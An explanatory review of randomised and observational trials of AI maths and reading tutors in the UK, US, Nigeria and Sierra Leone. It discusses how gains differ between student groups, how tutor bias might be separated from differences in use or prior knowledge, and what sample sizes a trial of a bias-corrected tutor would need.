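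Google and Eedi, a maths platform, tested Google's LearnLM model with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. When a student made a mistake, the platform randomly provided either a fixed hint or a text chat. In the chats, a human tutor either wrote the messages or checked messages drafted by LearnLM. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports that students succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics after LearnLM chats, 61% after human chats and 56% after hints.

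These are averages for all 165 students, too few for a useful comparison of, say, English learners with their classmates. Eedi cautions that the trial is not definitive proof that AI tutoring works. The human tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with little or no editing. Their checks may have removed obvious stereotypes, but they could have missed vaguer hints for some students, as any review of single responses could. The platform also presented the tutor to students as a person, so the trial didn't test how students react to the same words when they know a machine wrote them.

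Tutor CoPilot uses AI to suggest what a human tutor could say. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a randomised trial with 783 tutors who taught maths online to students in a southern US school district. Students were about four percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had the suggestions, according to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, and the gains were largest for students of the least experienced tutors. Tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

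This could narrow gaps between students if those from poorer families more often get inexperienced tutors. But results broken down by type of tutor don't show which groups of students benefited. An inexperienced tutor may also pass on a biased suggestion that a good tutor might improve, so the students who gain most on average could also be the most exposed to bias.

### Larger gains for girls in Nigeria

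*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme for first-year senior secondary students in Edo State, Nigeria. For six weeks, randomly chosen students attended after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Their scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, and by 0.23 on the English part.

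Girls gained more than boys, and students who started with higher grades gained more than those who started with lower ones. The programme could therefore have narrowed one gap while widening another. These results don't show how Copilot responded to different students, because girls may have attended more sessions or asked better questions, and stronger students may have understood more of what they read. The sessions also gave students extra time on English, so they could have made some of the gains without AI.

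*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that used AI during ordinary lessons instead. The trial enrolled 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classes and asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029). The p-value implies a 95% range of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so even the average effect could be very small or very large.

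These effects are much bigger than Khanmigo's, but they are hard to compare because the tests, the length of the programmes and the teaching that other students received all differed. A tutor that helps girls more than boys in Edo State may not do so in Tennessee, particularly if attendance explains the difference.

### A school maths study without random assignment

The Maryland results came out alongside a more encouraging study that Jing Liu also worked on. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, reached 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

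Goblins seemed to engage English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to reach. Liu suspects it helped that the tutor could speak with students aloud, including in Spanish and six other languages. Goblins says on its website that gains held across gender, ethnicity and language, and that English learners were slightly overrepresented among the heaviest users.

Students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, and more motivated students may have solved more problems and also learned more elsewhere. This could be true in every group, so similar gains for boys and girls, or for English learners and their classmates, would not show that Goblins caused them. The evidence on use is more convincing. About half the students reached two problems a week, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common target for educational software.

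### Access, use and prior knowledge

Learning gains alone can't identify a biased tutor, as the invented example in the next table shows. In both cases, group B gains half as much as group A.

| | Group A | Group B, less use | Group B, worse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the tutor | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Gain per session (standard deviations) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Total gain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

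If group B used the tutor less, retraining the model would not help much. The school might need to set aside time for using the tutor or provide laptops. Better hints would help more than extra time if the tutor gave group B worse responses.

Low use is common even when schools set aside time. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues studied about 350 elementary school students in two high-poverty districts. The schools expected at least two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI reading tutor, but students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Human encouragement raised weekly use by one to four minutes but did not improve reading. Robinson told Chalkbeat that students never used the tutor enough to show whether it worked (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

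Use also depends on students' circumstances. In a trial with university marketing students, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant effect on performance, but students without jobs used the tutor more than those who worked. Working students may have less time to use a tutor and so benefit less from it, even if the tutor itself is fair.

Prior knowledge affects how much students learn from the same amount of practice. Oreopoulos and Low cite research on Khan Academy in which weaker students learned less per hour. Such a gap can appear even if the tutor gives every student the same hints.

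Comparing only students who used the tutor equally often doesn't fully solve the problem, because poor responses may be why some students stop using it. Suppose a tutor keeps misinterpreting what English learners say, and most of them give up after a week. Those who continue may be the ones it interprets best, so a comparison limited to regular users would hide much of the bias. Researchers can learn more by following everyone with access, recording when students stop and auditing the responses they received just before.

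### AI and human tutors in England

England's government plans to provide AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that tutors want the Department for Education to consult them first because they worry that the tools will lack human oversight.

In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human teaching. According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and the researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking".

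The effect of an AI tutor on disadvantaged pupils depends on whether they would otherwise have had a human tutor. An AI tutor that is worse than a human one could still help a pupil who has no tutor, but a pupil who loses a human tutor to it would probably be worse off. If richer families keep paying for human tutors, the gap between rich and poor pupils could persist even though the AI tutor treats every pupil identically. A bias test on the AI tutor would not detect this, because the inequality comes from who gets which kind of tutor.

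### Testing a corrected tutor on students

None of these trials compared a tutor that developers had corrected for bias, or trained on more diverse data, with the original version. So they can't show whether either remedy improves learning or narrows gaps between groups.

The NUMI trial shows that such a comparison is practical, since the program assigned each student to a version at login. However, the effect is likely to be small and therefore hard to detect. Suppose the tutor raises the share of correct answers on a later test by three percentage points, but biased responses reduce that benefit by a third for one group. Correcting the bias would raise that group's score by one percentage point. If about half the answers are correct, a trial would need about 39,300 students in that group for each version to detect this, a hundred times as many as for a ten-point effect.

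Researchers could first measure an earlier effect, such as whether a student gets the next attempt right after a mistake. If the correction raised that rate from about 50% to about 55%, they would need about 1,570 mistakes with each version of the tutor, and somewhat more because mistakes by the same student are alike. But Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A trial of a corrected tutor would therefore also need a test that students take without the tutor.
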